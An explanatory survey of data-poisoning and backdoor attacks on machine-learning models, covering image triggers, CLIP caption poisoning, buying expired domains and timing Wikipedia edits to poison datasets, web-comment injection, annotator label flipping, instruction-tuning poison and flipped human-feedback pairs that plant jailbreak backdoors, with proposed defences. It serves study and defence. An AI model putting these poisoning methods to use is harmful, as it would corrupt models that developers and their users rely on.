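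The association can be narrow. Chen and colleagues tested each backdoor with wrong keys, such as a different pair of glasses, and none activated it. Their networks with glasses triggers had accuracies between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network.

Accuracy on clean images falls if the trigger is too faint. Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon into 1,154 poisoned faces. Clean accuracy was 97.22% with the cartoon at 5% opacity, but 95.59% at 2%. A likely explanation is that when the trigger is nearly invisible, the poisoned images are effectively over a thousand mislabelled ordinary faces, and the network can't fit them without changing how it classifies other faces.

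The trigger neurons can survive retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network for American road signs, kept its early layers and retrained the later ones on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than one built from an unpoisoned American network. With the trigger present, it classified 61.6% correctly, compared with 70.2% for the unpoisoned version. The backdoor remained, but in a much weaker form, as a loss of accuracy.

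### Triggers with correct labels

Most backdoor attacks change both the image and its label, as Zhao and colleagues note, but changing labels alone can also plant a backdoor. A reviewer can easily catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The attacker could instead put the trigger on real speed-limit signs, but the network can then classify them by their normal appearance, so training does little to teach it the trigger.

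Schwarzschild and colleagues describe two ways around this. Turner and colleagues (2018) first alter each correctly labelled image to make it harder to classify, then add the patch. The patch then becomes an easier clue than the image's normal features. Saha and colleagues (2019) leave the patch out of the training images. They use feature collision to give a normal-looking image from the desired class nearly the same features as a patched image from another class. The attacker shows the patch only when using the backdoor.

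Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the two methods in roughly their original settings. The attacks succeeded in 86% of trials with 500 poisoned images and 69% with 800.

### Poisoned captions

An attacker has less reason to give poisoned examples correct labels when nobody checks them. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It has one network that turns an image $a$ into a vector $f(a)$ and another that turns a caption $b$ into a vector $g(b)$. Training makes the similarity $\langle f(a), g(b)\rangle$ high for matching pairs and low for other pairs. To classify an image, a user compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one with the highest similarity.

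Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned contrastive image-text models by pairing an image with captions for something else. To make a model associate an unrelated photograph with basketball, they added the photograph to the training data several times, each time with a different caption about basketball. Training can bring a false pair together by moving either the image's vector or the caption's. Using different captions makes training more likely to move the image's vector, because moving one image is easier than moving many captions.

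With three poisoned image-caption pairs among 3 million, the model gave one chosen photograph the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of trials. To create a backdoor, the attacker put a small patch on many different images and captioned them all with the desired class. With 300 of these pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the patch made the model give that class in half of the tests. The patch dominated the model's representation of images, raising the similarity between two random images from about 0.1 to 0.78 when both had it. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

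Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, but with 75, it weakened once the set grew beyond a million. Souly and colleagues later found something similar in language models, though in Carlini and Terzis's experiments the fixed number of poisoned pairs clearly had to be large enough. Bigger models were also easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

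The design has since become a standard test for defences. *CleanCLIP* (2023), for example, uses 1,500 patched images with swapped captions in a set of 3 million.

### How the attacks fared in a common test

Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that many published success rates depended on convenient test conditions. They reproduced four attacks under roughly the original conditions, then changed one condition at a time.

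Training with a standard optimiser and random crops and flips cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, of the polytope attack from 88% to under 20%, and of Turner and colleagues' trigger from 86% to 1%. Feature collision's success rate dropped to 4% when the victim was ResNet-18 instead of the small network in the original test. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly altered, including a cat that had become unrecognisable.

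A fixed poisoning rate was also a poor basis for comparing attacks, because their success depended on the size of the training set. With 1% of the images poisoned, growing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered the polytope attack's success rate from 100% to 26% but raised that of Turner and colleagues' trigger from 6% to 92%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran six attacks under common rules, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the two middle columns, the developer freezes a network except for its last layer and trains only that layer. The attacker has the network in one of these columns and has to guess it in the other.

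| Attack | Near-original conditions | Frozen network, known | Frozen network, unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |
| Turner's trigger | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Saha's trigger | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Two attacks still worked well in some settings. Bullseye polytope, a refinement that places the target near the middle of the surrounding region, was strong when the attacker had the exact frozen network, and its success rate reached 100% on TinyImageNet. Without that knowledge, its success rate was only about 10%. Gradient matching was the only attack that did well on CIFAR-10 when the network was trained from scratch. In the same setting on TinyImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time and Bullseye polytope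 44%, but each was tested in only 25 trials. Geiping and colleagues later raised gradient matching's average success rate on CIFAR-10 to 41% by designing the poison against six networks of three different types at once.

The benchmark makes the early claims for correct-label attacks look inflated, but it left out triggers with false labels, so it doesn't weaken the results of Gu and Chen and their colleagues. The limit of 8 levels keeps the images looking natural, which matters only if someone checks them. An attacker could make much larger changes to images in a huge web dataset that nobody reviews.

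### Image and image-text models in 2025 and 2026

Research has since moved towards models that take in images and text together and answer in words. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on these models, several of which clearly derive from the older designs. Liu and Zhang (2025) poison the part of the model that encodes images, so that it gives any image with the trigger the representation of an image the attacker chose. The language part then describes the chosen image. This resembles feature collision, except that the attacker changes the encoder instead of leaving it fixed.

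Other attacks use no visible patch. Xu and colleagues (2024) use no trigger and teach a model to describe images of one concept as if they showed another. Zhong and colleagues (2025) use a mismatch between picture and text as the trigger, such as an object whose colour differs from the description. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the trigger is a concept already present in some of the images. The attacker relabels images that strongly show the concept and leaves their pixels unchanged, so there is no added mark to detect. However, the attacker in this paper has full control of the training process, as in Gu and colleagues' work, so the paper doesn't show that an outsider who only supplies images could do the same.

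Li and colleagues compare the attacks by the kind of access they need, but do not give success rates under the same conditions. The question Schwarzschild and colleagues asked in 2020 therefore remains largely open for the newer attacks, which may work well in their own papers and still fail when a developer uses a different encoder or training recipe. The older result on captions is better supported, because Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset, the model size and the number of poisoned pairs. But their largest training set had 15 million pairs, far fewer than the 400 million used to train the original CLIP.

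## How poisoned data gets into collected datasets

Carlini and Terzis put their false image-caption pairs directly into the training set. An outside attacker would have to get them into a dataset that someone else collects, and might not know which parts of the web that person will copy. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that this can be easier than it sounds, because many publishers of large datasets reveal which web content they use, and some also reveal when they will copy it.

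### Images behind old links

Most large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright or privacy concerns often keep curators from distributing copies. Each developer therefore downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the curators made the list. Whoever controls a website can replace an image without changing its caption in the list. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the curator saw one image at an address and the developer downloads another.

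The attacker can take over a website's address without breaking into the site, because domain names are leased and anyone can take over the lease after an owner stops paying. The new owner can serve any image at the old addresses, and every later download of the dataset will include it.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired. They then calculated what share of the images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains that hosted the most images per dollar.

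| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share $1,000 would buy (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
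| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, control of 0.01% of the images cost only $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. (The text of the final paper puts the range for $1,000 at 0.02–0.79%, which conflicts with its own table. The higher range comes from an earlier version, in which Carlini and colleagues assumed a budget of $10,000.)

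The old face datasets have the highest exposed percentage, because their links have had the longest time to expire, but the largest datasets have more exposed images. The exposed percentage is 0.61% for FaceScrub, or about 600 images, and 0.01% for LAION-2B-en, or over 200,000. An attacker can therefore poison far more images in the largest datasets, which matters for attacks that depend more on the number of poisoned images than on the poisoning rate.

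New datasets are also exposed, because domains can lapse while the data is still being collected. The curators of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed by the time it was released. On that day, $1,000 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of the dataset.

Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one, answered every image request with an error and logged the requests. They counted over 800 dataset downloads in six months. The true number may be higher, because their method missed downloads spread over several IP addresses.

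An attacker who can't edit the captions can still choose which captioned images to replace. To make a model label an unrelated photograph "apple", the attacker would serve that photograph at 1,000 addresses whose captions already mention apples. Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-type model on it. The attack gave six of ten target images a wrong label and made nine of ten harmless images set off a filter for sexual content. Each target took 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The success rates are rough because they come from one trained model, but they show that the attack can work without the attacker writing the captions. The researchers also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none.

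### Hashes and what they cost

Curators can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image next to its link. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one byte of the file produces a different fingerprint. The developer's download tool recomputes the fingerprint and discards any image that doesn't match. This works as long as the curators computed the hashes before the attacker took over the domain.

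A strict hash check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and compared them with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still available.

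Checking images with a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But attackers can make images that defeat it, and it is meant to ignore barely visible pixel changes like those used in feature collision and gradient matching.

After hearing from the researchers, the curators of six of the ten datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION datasets) published SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Both this check and LAION-400M's hashes are optional. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the study, but hardly anyone used them. Among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

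The conference reviewers complained that the attack exposes no new weakness because it works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The complaint is fair as a judgement of the paper's novelty, but datasets without the protection are still open to the attack.

Researchers still rely on link lists in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes using img2dataset to fetch images for DataComp, another large collection of links. Only 76.1% remained after the download stage. *Theia* (2026) presents a download tool for Incidents1M, whose publishers also supply links instead of images. The tool rejects partial files and error pages disguised as images, and replaces dead links with others from the list. These checks establish that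 an image arrived intact, but not that it is the image the curators labelled. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled a cleaned re-release of LAION-5B and tested whether each address still responded, a test that a domain an attacker had just bought would pass.

Curators who can store the images themselves avoid the problem. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, but only because its images are understood to be in the public domain.

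### Edits just before a snapshot

Developers may download regular snapshots of Wikipedia instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker who can predict when that will happen can make a malicious edit just beforehand, and the edit will stay in the snapshot after editors have removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

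In 2022 Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, copied the English edition twice a month. Each run took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. In 18 months of edit history, they found that about 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. They combined these timings to estimate, without making any edits themselves, that 6.5% of malicious edits would make it into the copy.

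The estimate could be too high or too low. It doesn't account for blocks on vandals or limits on how fast one user can edit, which would make a large attack much harder. But it also assumes the attacker tries only once per article, and its timings come from edits that somebody reverted, whereas an attacker wouldn't need to time an edit that nobody notices.

Other languages were often easier targets. Of the 35 other Wikipedias in the study, 22 had a higher estimated success rate than the English one, and the highest rate was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so their snapshots are easier to predict. Datasets in these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

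Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so with a 24-hour copying period, about 90% of articles would be safe from a malicious edit made at a random time, unless the attacker kept restoring it. The other defence is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would leave a fifth as much vandalism. Neither defence works well on articles that few people watch, or against changes that look reasonable to a human reader.

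Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In January 2026 it decided to publish its snapshots only once a month and to begin replacing the old files with a new export, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, its public task tracker. The decision does not include the random ordering or waiting period that the researchers proposed. A monthly schedule gives attackers fewer opportunities, but each one may be as predictable as before. The 2022 timings may not apply to the new export, but the file of current articles still comes from the old system.

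The new export comes with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A developer can use these to check that they received the file Wikimedia published, but the hash will still match if that file already contained a malicious edit.

In April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, added a revert-risk score to the records it supplies from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Customers could use the score to leave out doubtful edits, but harmful edits that look reasonable would still be hard to catch, as they are for human editors.

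### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only a small part of the text that language models train on. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Of the documents available for that corpus, 97% come from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public copy of much of the web. Neither of the defences above is easy to apply to Common Crawl, because web pages often change for legitimate reasons, which leaves no correct version to hash, and nobody reviews the changes.

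Graf and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get text into a web-crawled training corpus by commenting on other people's websites. They copied pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced real comments in the copies with poisoned ones, and ran the altered pages through the steps that produced Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
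| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the tests for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. Getting 250 pages through would take about $250 / 0.00134$, or 186,000 attempts.

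Whether that is a lot depends on what counts as an attempt. The calculation counts every page without comments as a failed attempt, but an attacker can see which pages have comments and skip the rest. If only posted comments count as attempts, the number falls to about 6,300.

But in a larger tally, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker has no accounts and still picks pages at random, the number of attempts rises to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues' own estimate is 100,000 to a million attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

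The filters removed most of the poisoned pages without detecting the poison itself. They score whole pages, and the poisoned comments averaged only 37.5 words. The same pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned versions. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the same comment on two websites still leaves two different pages. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve their survival, which makes sense if the host page largely determines the score.

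The figure of 250 is also less certain for short comments. Souly and colleagues used documents written for the attack, whereas a poisoned comment is only a few sentences in someone else's page. Graf and colleagues found that poisoned comments can shift a model's preferences, but they did not test a 250-page threshold.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. To test how this affects poisoned data, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters. The model rewrote them one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

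Poison made of strange text rarely survived. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce nonsense survived in 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetition of an instruction in 1.0%. When the poison was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger in only 6.7%. Without the trigger, the text can't plant a backdoor, though it may still be harmful to train on.

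Plain claims that one company is better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of pages. A model that rewrites well preserves what a paragraph asserts, whether or not it is true. If a developer rewrote the whole corpus this way, an attacker would need about 285,000 random attempts to get 250 surviving claims, instead of 186,000. Getting 250 surviving pages with random characters would take over 15 million attempts. The test used one model and one instruction, so the exact rates could easily differ elsewhere, but the gap between claims and random characters is large enough that it would probably remain.

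### Why advertisements failed as a route

Text placed through automated advertising seems unlikely to enter datasets built from Common Crawl. Anyone can buy space on other people's websites through an advertising exchange, and the website's owner doesn't approve each advertisement. But Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, before the browser runs any code, and at that point 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

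They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, which fills the slots. Most of the advertisements (75.9%) appeared in frames from another website. Browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the host page for security reasons, so the advertisements didn't end up in the page's extracted text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained text in the page itself, but all of it was either Google's own suggested links or stray code rather than text from an advertiser.

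The test covered only automated advertisements. Sponsored articles and advertisements that a website's owner places by hand can be ordinary text on the page, but they are hard to buy on thousands of sites at once.

### Limits of the comment study and proposed defences

Graf and colleagues never posted a comment on a real website, because this could have harmed the site and its users. They confirmed that posting worked on their own test installation of WordPress, the most common blogging software, set to allow anonymous comments. Real websites may have spam filters or moderators that don't show up in a saved copy of the page. A comment that a moderator deletes after an hour will reach the corpus only if a crawler arrives within that hour.

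The sampled pages also all came from an existing crawl, so the 0.13% doesn't include the chance that the crawler misses a page next time. Both omissions make the estimate too high. Assuming that the attacker picks pages at random makes it too low, because an attacker could choose pages with comments. They could also choose pages in English, which would avoid much of the loss from the English tests that removed 60% of the pages reaching them. The study used a single set of filters, from an open corpus, and the leading AI companies may crawl and filter the web quite differently. The 0.13% is therefore much more useful as evidence that ordinary filtering doesn't close this route than as a forecast of what an attack would cost.

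Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could separate comments from the main text when converting pages, then drop them or filter them more strictly. This would address a weakness of current filters, which treat a page as a single item, but it would also lose some useful discussion. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Comparing copies wouldn't help with comments already present in the first copy.

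Website owners could require accounts, limit how often people post and look for repetitive comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing it could protect many sites. But website owners have little reason to protect someone else's training data, and would mainly want to keep spam away from their readers.

Smaller languages may again be more exposed, because they have less text and the same number of comments makes up a larger share of it. Open corpora may also be more exposed, because attackers can test comments against their published filters. However, the failed attempt to improve the comments suggests that this helps little.

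### Shared repositories and insiders

Many developers download a finished dataset instead of collecting their own data, often from a site such as Hugging Face, where researchers share models and data. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which describes a dataset of photographs for detecting dog droppings, points out that the contents of a stable web address may change without notice, so users have to trust the host. Its creators therefore also publish the dataset under hashes, which are identifiers computed from the files that change if the files do. They still offer the dataset on Hugging Face, but encourage other researchers to cite the hashes in papers and scripts.

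Checking a dataset's hash protects a developer who already knows the hash of a good version. It doesn't help if somebody with write access poisons the dataset and then publishes a hash of the poisoned files. An insider, or an outsider with a stolen password, can also change captions and delete items, which most attackers in this section can't do.

Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume honest maintainers, curators and download tools. They did not test an insider attack, but they warn that a compromised maintainer could alter captions or give different versions of a dataset to different users. As a longer-term remedy, they propose a public record of every address, caption and hash, modelled on the public logs of website security certificates. Anyone could then compare their copy with other people's and detect a version prepared for one victim. This comparison would not reveal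 a caption that was false from the start, because it would be the same in every copy, so someone would still have to check it against the image.

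## How annotators can corrupt labels, answers and ratings

A person has to check whether a caption matches its image, and that person may be the attacker. Developers also rely on people to assign class labels, write answers to instructions and rate a model's answers. An annotator can corrupt the dataset without buying an expired domain or timing an edit, but can often change only one part of each example.

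### Label flipping and majority votes

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. A careful reviewer could notice the wrong labels, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* points out that the images contain no strange marks. It traces the attack to a 2011 study of support vector machines, in which well-chosen flips harmed even classifiers trained to be robust.

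Which labels an annotator flips matters because a classifier's answer depends mostly on similar training examples. Suppose 40 of 10,000 training images resemble the one the attacker cares about, and the classifier gives the most common label among those 40. Flipping 21 of those 40 labels changes the answer, whereas flipping 21 labels at random from the full set would probably miss all 40.

The usual protection is to have several people label each item and take the majority. If 5% of annotators collude on the same wrong label, and the developer assigns three annotators to each item at random, the chance that at least two of the three are colluders is

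$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

or about 0.73%. In a set of 100,000 items, that is some 725 corrupted labels, compared with 5,000 if one person labels each item and about 116 if five people do. Honest mistakes would raise the figure, since a colluder then needs only one mistaken colleague.

Random assignment provides much of the protection here. If annotators can pick their own items, the same 5% can use their 15,000 of the 300,000 votes to place two votes on each of 7,500 items they choose.

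### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer can also give more weight to reliable annotators. For a label with two options, if annotators make mistakes independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 2.2 for an accuracy of 90% and 0.4 for 60%, so one annotator with 90% accuracy outvotes two with 60%. Without known answers, the developer can estimate accuracy by scoring everyone against the majority labels, retaking the vote with the new weights, and repeating. Under this procedure, colluders who lie on most items soon lose their influence.

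When votes are weighted by annotators' estimated accuracy, colluders can gain influence by lying rarely. Someone who labels 1,000 items, lies on 20 and gets the rest right appears 98% accurate and has a log-odds weight of 3.9. Two honest annotators who are each 80% accurate have a combined weight of 2.8, so this one colluder outvotes both. If the honest annotators are each 95% accurate, their combined weight is 5.9 and they outvote the colluder. When 5% of annotators collude and each item gets three labels, the chance that a targeted item reaches at least one colluder is $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%, about 20 times the chance that most of its labels come from colluders.

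Weighting also fails when colluders outnumber honest annotators on some kind of item, such as text in a language few of the staff read. The colluders' agreement with each other then looks like accuracy. Hidden test questions with known answers help, unless the colluders can tell them apart from the items they want to corrupt.

### Backdoors planted through labels alone

Someone who only labels images can create a backdoor without adding a trigger to any training image. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* with FLIP, an attack that chooses false labels so that training on unaltered images changes the network in nearly the same way as training on images with a trigger.

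The attacker first trains "expert" networks on a conventional backdoored dataset, with the trigger on the images, and saves their parameters along the way. From a saved point $\theta_k$, the expert's next training step leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The attacker takes another step from the same point, this time with clean images in place of the triggered ones and with adjustable labels, and arrives at $\phi_{k+1}$. These labels can be mixtures, such as 70% truck and 30% deer, so the attacker can adjust them gradually to minimise

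$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}$$

Finally, the attacker flips the labels of only those images whose mixtures most strongly favour a wrong class. The method resembles gradient matching but changes labels instead of pixels.

On CIFAR-10, the FLIP attack changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels, which made a network classify 99.4% of trucks as deer when the images contained a faint wave pattern. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With black-and-white patches in the corners as the trigger, 300 changed labels were enough for a 95.3% success rate, but with three altered pixels, even 1,500 reached only 29.9%. Simpler ways of choosing which labels to change needed about ten times as many changes. One of them chose the images most similar to the trigger, so similarity alone does not explain FLIP's success.

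The attacker doesn't need to know the exact network. Labels designed for one ResNet reached 98% success on another with 1,500 flips, though only 40% when the developer trained just the last layer of a large pretrained network. It matters more that the attacker knows the images and can choose which labels to flip. With random assignment and three votes per image, a colluding 5% of annotators would control about 7 of every 1,000 labels they wanted to flip. They could design an attack around the 360 or so images they did control, but Jha and colleagues did not test this.

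Labels can also come from another model, when a developer trains a "student" network on a "teacher" network's outputs. A conventional backdoor in the teacher had only a 0.2% success rate in the student, but a version of FLIP that kept the mixed labels did transfer the backdoor.

### Auditing labels before training

Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE, a defence that trains a network on the suspect data and looks for images with unusual features within each class. However, Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, point out that this approach relies on a network that training has already fitted to the false labels.

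To measure the problem, they flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels with FLIP and ran the same simple check on the features of different networks. The check counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label. Its score is the probability that it rates a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an attack that makes a network classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with the poisoned network's features and 0.967 with those of DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. It scored 0.995 with features from the original network design trained on correct labels, so the false labels caused the low score, not the design.

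Dey and Islam's most effective audit compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class, and flags the image if it matches another class better than its labelled one. They then deleted the flagged images and retrained the model.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
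| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

A network trained on correct labels also mistakes 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats, so the attack does not account for all of the remaining 24.3%. Dogs are harder to protect because some look enough like cats to be relabelled without standing out. In the training set, 265 dogs could pass as cats under the neighbour check, while no truck could pass as a deer.

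A better detection score didn't always mean a safer model. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, scored 0.959, while class averages scored 0.951. Yet when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with class averages. The score measures the whole ranking, but a developer deletes only the top few per cent.

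The class-average audit also found only 1.4% of the flips made by an attacker who knew about it. But avoiding the audit made the attack much weaker. The attack succeeded about 24% of the time after the audit, and only four or five percentage points more often without any defence.

My main doubt, which Dey and Islam share, is that the audit may do much worse on medical scans or satellite images than on CIFAR-10, whose classes DINOv2 already separates with 96.3% accuracy. They also tested only one dataset and one network design, with one working trigger.

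### Poisoned answers to instructions

Written answers give an attacker more control, because the annotator or user may write the whole example. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied models fine-tuned on a public collection of tasks that anyone can contribute to. They aimed to make a model treat as positive any text that mentioned a certain phrase, such as the name of a fictional spy.

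To choose effective examples, they started from a very simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If a text mentions the phrase $x_T$ times and has a total score of $s$, with higher scores meaning more positive, then labelling it "positive" gives the phrase's weight the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{s}}$$

Training therefore raises the weight most when the text mentions the phrase often and otherwise looks negative. Wan and colleagues searched existing datasets for such texts, using a language model to rate how negative each one looked.

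The researchers trained the model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, five of which they had poisoned. They then inserted the trigger phrase into negative texts from 13 other tasks, ranging from product reviews to threat detection. With 100 falsely labelled poisoned examples, the model called 92.8% of these texts positive. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, which a reviewer would accept, the rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

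The small number is a little less surprising because 100 examples were about 2% of the training set. The spread to new tasks is the more important result. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, the phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, it lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

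Model size had no consistent effect on how easily models were poisoned across the two experiments. Larger models were easier to poison in the sentiment experiment, where a model with 3 billion parameters made over twice as many errors as one with 770 million. In the second experiment, the largest model, with 11 billion, was affected least.

Wan and colleagues also tried deleting the examples with the highest loss. When they measured loss after two passes over the data, deleting 6.3% of the training set removed half the poisoned examples and cut the attack's success rate to 35.2%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them would have required deleting 53.2% of the set.

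### How a reward model learns from pairs

Raters of a language model's answers usually see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model turns these choices into scores. It gives each answer $a$ a number $r(a)$, and treats the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the better answer scores two points higher, the model assigns an 88% probability to raters choosing it. A correct record has a loss of 0.13, but a flipped one has a loss of 2.13 and pulls the two scores strongly towards each other.

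The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far the language model moves from its starting version. A poisoned pair can therefore affect the language model only by corrupting these scores, because the attacker can't choose what the model writes at this stage. If the language model keeps refusing harmful requests, the reward model has no harmful answers to reward.

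Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used about 42,500 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to make models harmless. They added a trigger word to some of the prompts and flipped the labels on those pairs to mark the more harmful answer as preferred. Poisoning 212 pairs (0.5%) reduced the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 74%.

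The backdoor reached the final language model only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times as many. Poisoning 3% was enough if the reinforcement learning ran twice as long or if the poisoned prompts were all about a single topic. The backdoor then worked even on kinds of harmful requests that had not appeared in training. Fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not make it generalise in this way.

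### Direct preference optimisation

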